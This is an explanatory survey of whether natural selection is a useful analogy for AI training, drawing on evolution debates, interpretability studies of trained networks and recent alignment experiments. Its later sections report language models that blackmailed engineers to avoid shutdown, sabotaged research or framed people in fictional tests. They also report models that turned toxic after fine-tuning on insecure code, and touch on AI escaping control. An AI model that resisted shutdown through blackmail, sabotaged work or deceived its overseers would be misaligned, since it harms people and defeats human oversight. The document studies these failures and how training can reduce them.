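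*IABIED Book Review* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, is closer to evolution than this suggests. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model resembles the part of the brain that makes some experiences pleasant. Genes help build that part, and it then guides learning. But when the chatbot finds bad answers that score well, developers can collect new human judgements to correct the reward model. Natural selection would need many generations to make a comparable correction.

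*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to the work of a breeder with a purpose, instead of to natural selection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested the same. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour, although the breeding might fail if their abilities were far beyond ours.

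Garland's mice only partly support this suggestion. Breeding for distance made them run further but did not produce a simple desire to run at every opportunity, since few of them would work to earn a short run. Another objection is that a powerful AI would have far more options than it had in training, including ways to escape human control, and nobody can realistically test how it would behave if it had them.

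The philosopher William MacAskill listed other advantages AI developers have. They can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and can partly inspect its internal workings. They can also train it not to seek power, whereas selection strongly favours organisms that spread. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that these tools are real but very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence.

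Bensinger also said that the book uses evolution only to illustrate that the link between a training target and a mind's eventual goals is complicated by default, and that its case does not depend on the example. In a version of the argument without evolution, he said that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that balance one another only under training conditions. He added that current models already show conflicting and strange drives, and that developers' fixes tend to hide a problem without removing its cause, so a safeguard may fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

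This version is better because researchers can test each step on actual models. MacAskill answered that it still does not show that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely. He has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 percent. The human case can't settle this disagreement, because a single mismatch could occur whether mismatches are common or fairly rare.

### Social status as a success

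Eli Tyre drew a more hopeful lesson in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. People reliably learn what counts as high status in their own culture, whether that is money, military success or citations from other scientists. They pursue it with great ingenuity, and some spend decades on careers that would have made no sense to their ancestors. Tyre argued that selection had instilled a desire for status that survived the arrival of technological civilisation, and this made him much less confident that evolution had failed at alignment.

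In a footnote, Tyre raised the main objection himself, that he might be defining status to fit what humans turned out to seek. Our idea of social status may consist of exactly those parts of ancestral status-seeking that people in modern cultures still pursue. If humans had evolved to seek something slightly different, we would now call that "status", and the match would look just as good.

One reader noted that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, but that learning this had not made him seek out grooming. Humans seek what humans count as status, and we learned what that is partly by watching what they seek. Another reader pointed out that inclusive genetic fitness comes from a theory, so we can check whether people pursue it, but nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people pursue that.

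A simple count shows how misleading the status example could be. Suppose selection could have instilled 1,000 different goals, each with a 1 percent chance of taking hold, and about ten did. Someone who looked only at the goals people now have would see people vigorously pursuing all ten and conclude that instilling goals works every time, when it actually works about 1 percent of the time.

Finding at least one successful goal among 1,000 is very weak evidence about how often goals take hold. If each goal independently has a 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one takes hold is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, at least one success would also be practically certain, so the likelihood ratio between the two rates is almost exactly 1. But if someone had named a single goal in advance and it had then taken hold, the ratio would be 50 to 1 in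 favour of the higher rate.

### Tyre's narrower claim

Tyre later called his post badly written and replaced its claim with a narrower one. He accepts that selection did not align humans to inclusive genetic fitness, and says that the human desire for status does not show that alignment is easy. He now disputes one explanation of why selection failed, which he once believed himself. According to that explanation, selection could instil only goals close to the senses, such as a liking for sugar or for certain features in a mate, and so could never have produced a desire for something as abstract as genetic fitness.

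Status appears to be a counterexample. A man may still find a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that he is responding to visible features that once indicated fertility. But Tyre could find no similar list of sights and sounds that people want in place of status, and people seek prestige even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

The objection about drawing targets is much weaker against this claim, because Tyre now needs only one abstract goal that people pursue over many years and in unfamiliar settings. It does not matter how he found that goal, and its exact boundaries matter little.

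The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that evolution could instil many other abstract goals the way it instilled the desire for status. He thinks this desire starts with a reward the brain produces when another person, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about us. Learning then extends the reward to similar situations, such as online conversations. This works because the brain can use the same concept of happiness for itself and for others. It has no such shortcut for an arbitrary concept like genetic fitness. If Byrnes is right, selection can instil some abstract goals, but only those it can build from something the brain already detects.

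### dynomight's subgoals

dynomight tried to rescue more of the optimistic argument. Selection acts only through reproduction, so it never aimed at any smaller goal. Someone who is good at making attractive people laugh but has no children does not spread the genes responsible. Nevertheless, selection for reproduction happened to give us an aversion to rotting smells. If a process had selected for that aversion directly, it should have done at least as well. An unintended success is therefore evidence that the goal can be instilled. A failure says little, because the goal may simply not have mattered enough for reproduction.

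dynomight also saw the danger of choosing goals by their success. Modern people spend a lot of time watching short videos on their phones, but it would be silly to count this as successful alignment to watching videos. The remedy was to consider only lasting subgoals that were strongly tied to reproduction in ancestral conditions, such as not starving. dynomight took seven from a 2010 revision of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and scored each from 0, if modern people ignore it, to 10, if they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did:

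| Subgoal | Score | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, warmth and air | 9.5 | Many people eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People could do more to avoid traffic accidents |
| Friends and family | 6 | Television and other substitutes compete with friendship |
| Status | 10 | Interest seems undiminished |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology provides substitutes |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | The ancestral level is very uncertain |
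| Raising children | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but many people go to great lengths to have children |

The average is 8.2. The scores are invented, as dynomight says, but the restriction is an improvement because it selects goals by their importance in the past.

Using a list of goals that mattered for ancestral reproduction does not completely remove the bias towards successes, since psychologists draw up such lists by studying what people want now. Suppose 20 goals mattered and evolution instilled 8 of them. The success rate would be 40 percent, but a list based on present desires would contain only the 8 successes. Getting enough iodine is one plausible missing entry, since a shortage in pregnancy can damage a child's brain, yet people have no known appetite for iodine. Treating failures as uninformative makes the bias worse when estimating a success rate, but does no harm if the aim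 is only to show that a goal can be instilled.

dynomight ends up undecided about evolution as a whole. People pursue the subgoals well, but the subgoals no longer add up to reproduction, as the lack of interest in sperm donation shows. On the other hand, birth control could have ended human reproduction and did not. Some couples even endure years of fertility treatment to have a child. Culture may deserve some of the credit, because parents who value children often raise children who value them too, and a trained AI might have nothing comparable to keep it on course.

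The optimistic argument still shows that some goals are reachable. Selection, acting on brains without foresight, produced a lasting and flexible desire for status, so a lasting and flexible desire for something abstract is possible. This does not show that a designer can choose the goal. In the count above, only ten of the 1,000 goals took hold, so a designer who picked one beforehand would have a 1 percent chance of success, however strongly people pursued those ten.

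Selection experiments such as Weber's on fly wings are better evidence on that point, because the experimenters chose their targets in advance and still got what they selected for. But wing proportions are easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI cares about human welfare.

### What the pessimists have to show

Pessimists can also choose their target after seeing the result. In the count, 990 goals fail to take hold, and someone who looked only at those would conclude that instilling goals never works. To count a missing desire as a failure, pessimists have to show that selection favoured it.

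People who argue from human evolution to AI have a good answer to the charge that they picked fitness because people do not pursue it. The theory of natural selection singles out fitness, whatever people turn out to want. But selection for traits that increase fitness is different from selection for a desire to increase fitness. That desire may never have arisen, since nobody had the concept of fitness until recently. If it never arose, selection could not have favoured it, and its absence does not show that selection acted on it and failed to spread it. Current language models, by contrast, can learn about their training objective from text before training on that objective is complete.

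This reply has limits, because people have long understood what descendants are and could want as many as possible without knowing about genes. If status could become a goal, perhaps having as many descendants as possible could too. Most people want some children but not as many as they could have, so the pessimists' example survives in a weaker form. It is unclear whether a heritable desire for as many descendants as possible ever arose, or whether it would have led to more surviving descendants than a mixture of ordinary desires.

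The pessimists' examples of particular desires need the same care. The usual account is that selection made sex pleasurable because it led to children. That is plausible for men, but biologists still disagree about whether selection ever favoured orgasm in women for its own effects. Anyone who claims that women's desires no longer serve the function they were selected for must first establish what that function was.

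Some optimists judge what evolution favours by the success of a whole species. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence enormously increased the success of humans, who now number about 8 billion, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The essay adds that if intelligence usually turned against reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out. But fitness is relative, so if everyone has twice as many children, nobody's fitness changes. The size of the human population is therefore poor evidence that people pursue their own fitness. The lack of ruins may mean only that intelligence like ours rarely evolves.

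### Whether human evolution is informative at all

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks both sides should stop using the comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that what happened to humans had causes that are missing from AI development.

Pope begins by attributing the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers do not throw away billions of steps of learning for each step they keep, so Pope sees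 no similar source of sudden progress in AI.

Pope explains human goals in a similar way. Each person's brain starts learning afresh, guided by inherited rewards such as the pleasure of sweet food, none of which refers to genetic fitness. Nobody alive today grew up on the ancestral savannah, so Pope sees ancestral and modern humans as the results of two training runs on different data, and expects them to behave differently. He therefore disagrees with the pessimists, who treat humans as one system that was trained on the savannah and changed its behaviour in the modern world.

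Pope compares using human evolution to predict AI behaviour to learning about cars from a company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other manufacturers learn nothing from this about whether their own cars will explode. He thinks humans would have turned out as they did whether or not trained systems generally tend to go wrong in this way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

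The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that we would surely be more optimistic about AI if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people had consciously devoted themselves to genetic fitness. He concluded that what we actually see must make us less optimistic. Pope answered that the world Mowshowitz described is close to impossible.

Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely humans were to pursue fitness. Suppose the chance was 1 percent if trained systems usually adopt their objectives, and 0.1 percent if they usually do not. If humans did pursue fitness, that would be strong evidence that trained systems usually adopt their objectives, with a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. The fact that they do not is almost no evidence against that claim, because the ratio is only 99.9 to 99, or about 1.01.

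Mowshowitz also doubted that the idea of separate training runs is reassuring. If a person's goals depend so heavily on what they experience while learning, then an AI's goals will depend on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details. Pope agreed that training determines an AI's goals and asked where else they could come from. They disagree about how well developers can control the result, which we can't learn from human evolution.

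Pope says that we can set evolution aside if we understand what caused the human leap and know that AI development lacks that cause. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputes that we understand the cause. Animals already had ways of passing on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About 10 percent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which could support a great deal of imitation. If the benefits of passing on knowledge were as large as Pope thinks, it is odd that other species left them unused.

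Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new kind of process, a second evolution in which ideas and practices compete. This process could have produced the use of fire, language and trade without a large increase in how much each child learned from its parents. The abilities of modern children cannot show whether such an increase occurred, because thousands of generations of selection in cultural surroundings have changed those abilities. Similarly, chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but this does not show that their wild ancestors became dogs because they were unusually docile.

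One commenter objected that none of the older channels could carry general knowledge about the world before people had language. That seems right, but it partly supports Kulveit, since language is the kind of invention that might produce a sudden leap. Kulveit's argument mainly concerns the growth of abilities, and hardly affects Pope's point that modern people learn their goals in modern conditions. It also doesn't help the pessimists much, because nobody can say with confidence that AI will repeat the rapid growth of human abilities if the cause of that growth is unknown. Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution.

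Pope proposes a more direct way to test whether alignment survives an increase in ability. Researchers can combine any existing alignment method with any method for making a model more capable, and measure whether the alignment method becomes less effective.

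## Evidence from trained neural networks

Pope's test is possible because engineers can train a network, change something and train it again. Most researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, examine only the finished network. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra thinks this habit leads to the kind of mistake that Gould and Lewontin found in biology.

### Saphra's case against studying only the finished network

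Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, opens with the old European belief that small birds fed cuckoo chicks out of Christian hospitality. That explanation fails once we consider how cuckoos evolved. Saphra thinks researchers make a similar mistake with neural networks when they find a neuron or a pattern that makes sense to them and assume that the network depends on it.

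But the structure may have helped early in training and later stopped being useful, or it may be a side effect that never helped. In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra uses biologists' terms for these possibilities, "vestigial" and "spandrel", and mentions the human chin as a proposed spandrel.

Researchers often test a structure by ablation, removing or disabling part of a network to see what changes. Saphra argues that the result can mislead. A useless part may be so entangled with others that removing it does damage, and removing a part may do no harm even though the network depended on it earlier in training to reach its final state. She recommends examining saved versions from throughout training, comparing networks trained from different random starts, and intervening during training.

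Saphra accepts that some claims need no historical evidence, since people could tell that hearts pump blood without knowing about evolution. The claim that hearts pump blood is about function in Cummins's sense. Her argument matters most for explaining why training produced a structure, a question that tests of the finished network can rarely settle.

### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

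Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Ablation studies gave conflicting results on whether the network needs these neurons to recognise that class. In one study, removing selective neurons made the network worse at recognising some classes, though not always the classes those neurons responded to, and better at recognising others.

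Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, gave two reasons to distrust ablation studies. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that developed with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network had to develop selective neurons. And if several neurons do the same job, removing one may have no effect.

They changed the training objective instead. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

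(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average response to the class it responds to most and b is its average response to the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity to the objective, so that training would push it down or up, and trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting.

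In the network ResNet18, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on new images from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy fell below its original level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.1. A smaller network, ResNet20, was just as accurate with selectivity reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero. Increasing selectivity made every network less accurate. The most selective combinations of neurons also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply shifted into combinations.

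These networks can therefore classify images with far less selectivity than they normally develop. Ordinary networks may still use that selectivity, just as humans use haemoglobin to carry oxygen even though octopuses carry it without haemoglobin. In addition, Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on new images, whereas training reduces error on the training images. If selective neurons improve performance on the training images but worsen it on new ones, the training objective favoured them directly.

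Leavitt and Morcos say that selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance and can sometimes impair it, but they do not call it a byproduct. Saphra went further in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, saying that performance improves when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing, and that such a property might be vestigial. In Leavitt and Morcos's study, however, performance improved in only one of the three networks, and the study did not test whether selectivity had been useful earlier in training.

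### A grammatical pattern in a language model

Saphra's group applied her recommendations to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT has components called attention heads, which control how much it draws on each of the other words when processing a given word. Some heads come to focus on words that are grammatically related to the given word. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Researchers had noticed this pattern in 2019, and others had found that removing these heads did more damage than removing other heads.

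Saphra compared 25 BERT models trained from different random starts. Models with a stronger pattern were not significantly better at predicting words or at grammar. This may be only weak evidence against the pattern's importance, because if every model has it, the differences between them may be too small to matter. Similarly, the number of fingers has a heritability close to zero because the genes that determine it vary so little between people.

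Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, then watched the pattern develop. In all three of their training runs, it appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, while the loss fell steeply. Scores on a grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. To find out whether the pattern caused the improvement, the team changed the objective to penalise or reward attention between grammatically linked words. These are the averages of three runs after 100,000 steps:

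| Training | Loss (lower is better) | General language tests | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. But the models that never developed it still scored 0.67 on the grammar test, which asks which of two sentences is acceptable. Guessing would score 0.5, so these models had learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. The penalty also applied to all attention between linked words, so it may have done harm by cutting the network off from the most informative words, not just by preventing heads from specialising.

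The effect of the penalty depended on when the team lifted it. Lifting it after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, but the difference was no longer significant once the models had trained for longer. When the team kept the penalty for much longer, the pattern never appeared suddenly, even after they lifted it. Models did worst when the team lifted the penalty at around 6,000 steps, just as the models were switching to a different strategy.

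The paper itself uses the terms "spandrel" and "vestigial" for possibilities that its experiments count against. Loss was higher without the pattern, which suggests that the objective favoured the pattern for its effect. Strengthening the pattern raised the loss even more, so an intermediate amount was probably best, as under stabilising selection.

### An ability that appears and then fades

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. Researchers first saw it in networks they had designed and trained to do it, but large language models later developed it without any such effort.

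Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that the ability can also disappear. They trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels instead.

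Singh's team tested which strategy a network was using by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to the characters, so that the network could get the correct labels only from the prompt. The networks became good at this test and later lost the ability, while their training loss continued to fall. An earlier group had seen only the improvement because it stopped this kind of training after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh's team ran most of its experiments for 50 million.

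Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, explained the rise and fall using a two-layer network. When they swapped the labels of two characters in the prompt, the network gave the swapped label early in training, as the prompt implied, but later gave the label it had memorised. Even then, it could give the memorised label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, so it was not relying on memory alone.

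Both strategies used the same second layer, and the network switched between them by changing its first layer. When the team used training data on which only in-context learning worked, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. In-context learning therefore developed faster when the slower strategy also worked, because learning the slower strategy helped to form the second layer that both needed.

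In-context learning reduced the loss while it lasted, so the term "byproduct" would not fit it well, and the 2025 paper does not call it one. The second layer looks more like an exaptation because it served in-context learning before it served the later strategy, but both strategies probably shaped it from the start.

Someone who tested only the finished network would find no in-context learning and might wrongly conclude that the objective had never favoured it. But the fading depends on the training data. In-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and in twelve-layer networks when the prompt included an image identical to the one the network had to label. In the 2023 experiments, penalising large parameters also seemed to prevent the fading. These results do not imply that large language models will lose in-context learning, which they still have after very long training.

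### What repeated runs can show

Repeated training runs, like Garland's replicate lines of mice, help separate the effects of an objective from those of chance. BERT's grammatical pattern appeared suddenly in all three runs, but it was more stable afterwards in some than in others. In-context learning faded in both runs of the 2023 experiments.

Two or three runs are weak evidence that a property always appears. If a property developed in only 37 percent of runs, it would appear in all three of three runs about 1 time in 20. Leavitt and Morcos used 20 runs, and a property would have to develop in about 86 percent of runs to appear in all 20 that often.

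Other properties differ between training runs. Saphra and colleagues trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. To check whether one cluster was just an earlier stage of the other, they examined versions saved throughout training. Classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, but some others moved to the cluster that generalised better. The training objective therefore did not fully determine how a classifier would treat unfamiliar text.

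If networks reach an equally low loss with and without a property, that property is not essential to reaching it. But a property that appears in every training run may still be a byproduct, as the thumping sound is in every heart. Repeated runs are also hardest to obtain for the systems people most want to understand. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share versions saved during training, and that researchers even more rarely get to examine more than one run of a large model.

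### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that calculated the colour of every pixel from its position. Visitors chose their favourites from 15 pictures at a time, and the site made altered copies of the networks that produced them.

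Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it calculated. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random initial parameters, to reproduce the skull image. The two networks' images look identical. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the team could display each neuron's values as an image.

In the evolved network, the left and right sides matched from the early layers onwards, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes and mouth. Changing a single parameter could open the mouth or make one eye wink. The trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer, and changing any one parameter distorted the skull in a meaningless way. The paper calls this a "fractured entangled representation" because separate parts of the network represent the same idea (fractured) and a change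 to one feature also alters unrelated ones (entangled).

The objective scored only pixel colours, so it did not directly favour or oppose this disorder. Calling the disorder a byproduct of how training produced the picture is reasonable, but it is an interpretation. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter".

The comparison does not show that gradient descent produces messier networks than evolution, because the trained network had a fixed target and visitors to Picbreeder did not. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolving networks towards a fixed target would often produce the same disorder. Visitors also chose among altered copies, which favoured networks that still produced sensible pictures after small changes. This could have indirectly favoured an orderly interior, whereas gradient descent involved no comparable pressure towards one.

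It is also uncertain how far the result applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models but say the disorder might remain even when the answers are correct. If so, only studies of the networks' internal workings could reveal it.

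One such study, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *I Can See Everything*, found contrary evidence. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the language model Qwen3-32B. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these had one main function. Mowshowitz considers the work important but somewhat overstated. The finding is stronger evidence against entanglement than against fracture, because several neurons with one function each could still duplicate the same function.

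### Training on insecure code

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a narrow task, using examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, now known as emergent misalignment, was greatest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

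In the team's control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Insecure code alone was not enough either, because the effect did not appear when the examples presented the flawed code as educational. The cause may have been that the assistant gave people bad code without a good reason.

Calling the toxic answers a byproduct is also an interpretation, but a good one. The training examples contained only code, so the objective could not have directly favoured toxic answers to other questions. Training on code could still change those answers because they depend on many of the same parameters, as the formula for side effects of a training step implies. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in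 similar ways on the training prompts and on the questions used to test its behaviour.

Later work suggests why the side effect is so broad. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced the effect with other bad examples, including harmful medical advice, and have traced it to internal features that represent a persona. Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model learns to change its whole persona more easily than it learns the narrow behaviour alone. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, but none of their runs clearly behaved better at a similar or lower training loss.

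If this account is right, then in Sober's terms there was selection *for* the change of persona, because it helped the model to predict insecure code, but only selection *of* the toxic answers, which came with the persona.

Minder and colleagues (2026) object that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, and recommend mixing in harmless examples. In ordinary training, other examples might correct such side effects, as images of 9s did for the network that was learning to recognise 4s. The insecure-code experiment therefore shows how far side effects can spread when little in the data corrects them, but not how often they survive in commercial models. Betley's team later found that even training on harmless data, in this case outdated names for birds, could cause unexpected shifts in a model's apparent identity.

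### Training against a test

Developers at Anthropic had the opposite problem, because some of their safety training did not generalize far enough. In fictional test scenarios, Claude and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. Its percentages are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

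| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, despite having far less training data. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

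The training examples that resembled the tests always showed good behaviour in the same kind of story. A model that avoids blackmail in general and one that has only learned how to act in that kind of story would satisfy the training objective equally well. A good test score after training on these examples is therefore poor evidence of a general change. The advice examples put a human user in the dilemma instead of the AI, so the improvement they produced on the tests is much more informative.

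Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misbehaviour fell only to 19 percent. The quality of the answers mattered, but the rewriting may have improved more than their reasoning.

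The team also investigated where the blackmail came from. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so the team thinks that when Claude had to act on its own using software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including stories about dangerous AIs. The team considers it less likely that safety training rewarded blackmail by accident, or that blackmail was a side effect of training for other skills.

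Several results support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on such stories together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding descriptions of software tools to safety-training chats also helped, although the tools were of no use in those chats.

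The team also notes that misbehaviour continued to fall during reinforcement learning, which suggests that reward had not caused it. But this experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether rewards for other skills, such as coding, had encouraged blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues describe the blackmail as a return to the model's "pretraining prior", its expectations from learning to predict text, rather than as a byproduct. If they are right, the first training objective favoured plausible continuations of such stories, and later training failed to remove the habit in some situations. The blackmail would then be closer to a vestige of an earlier objective than to a side effect of safety training.

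The problem persists. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from inside Anthropic in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

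The agents' use of several benchmarks at once may partly explain this success. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations, for example. A model is less likely to do well on several different tests by learning the peculiarities of one. Each method also targeted a single, well-defined failure. Making a model more honest in new tests of honesty is easier than improving its general behavior, which the audits in *Teaching Claude Why* were meant to measure.
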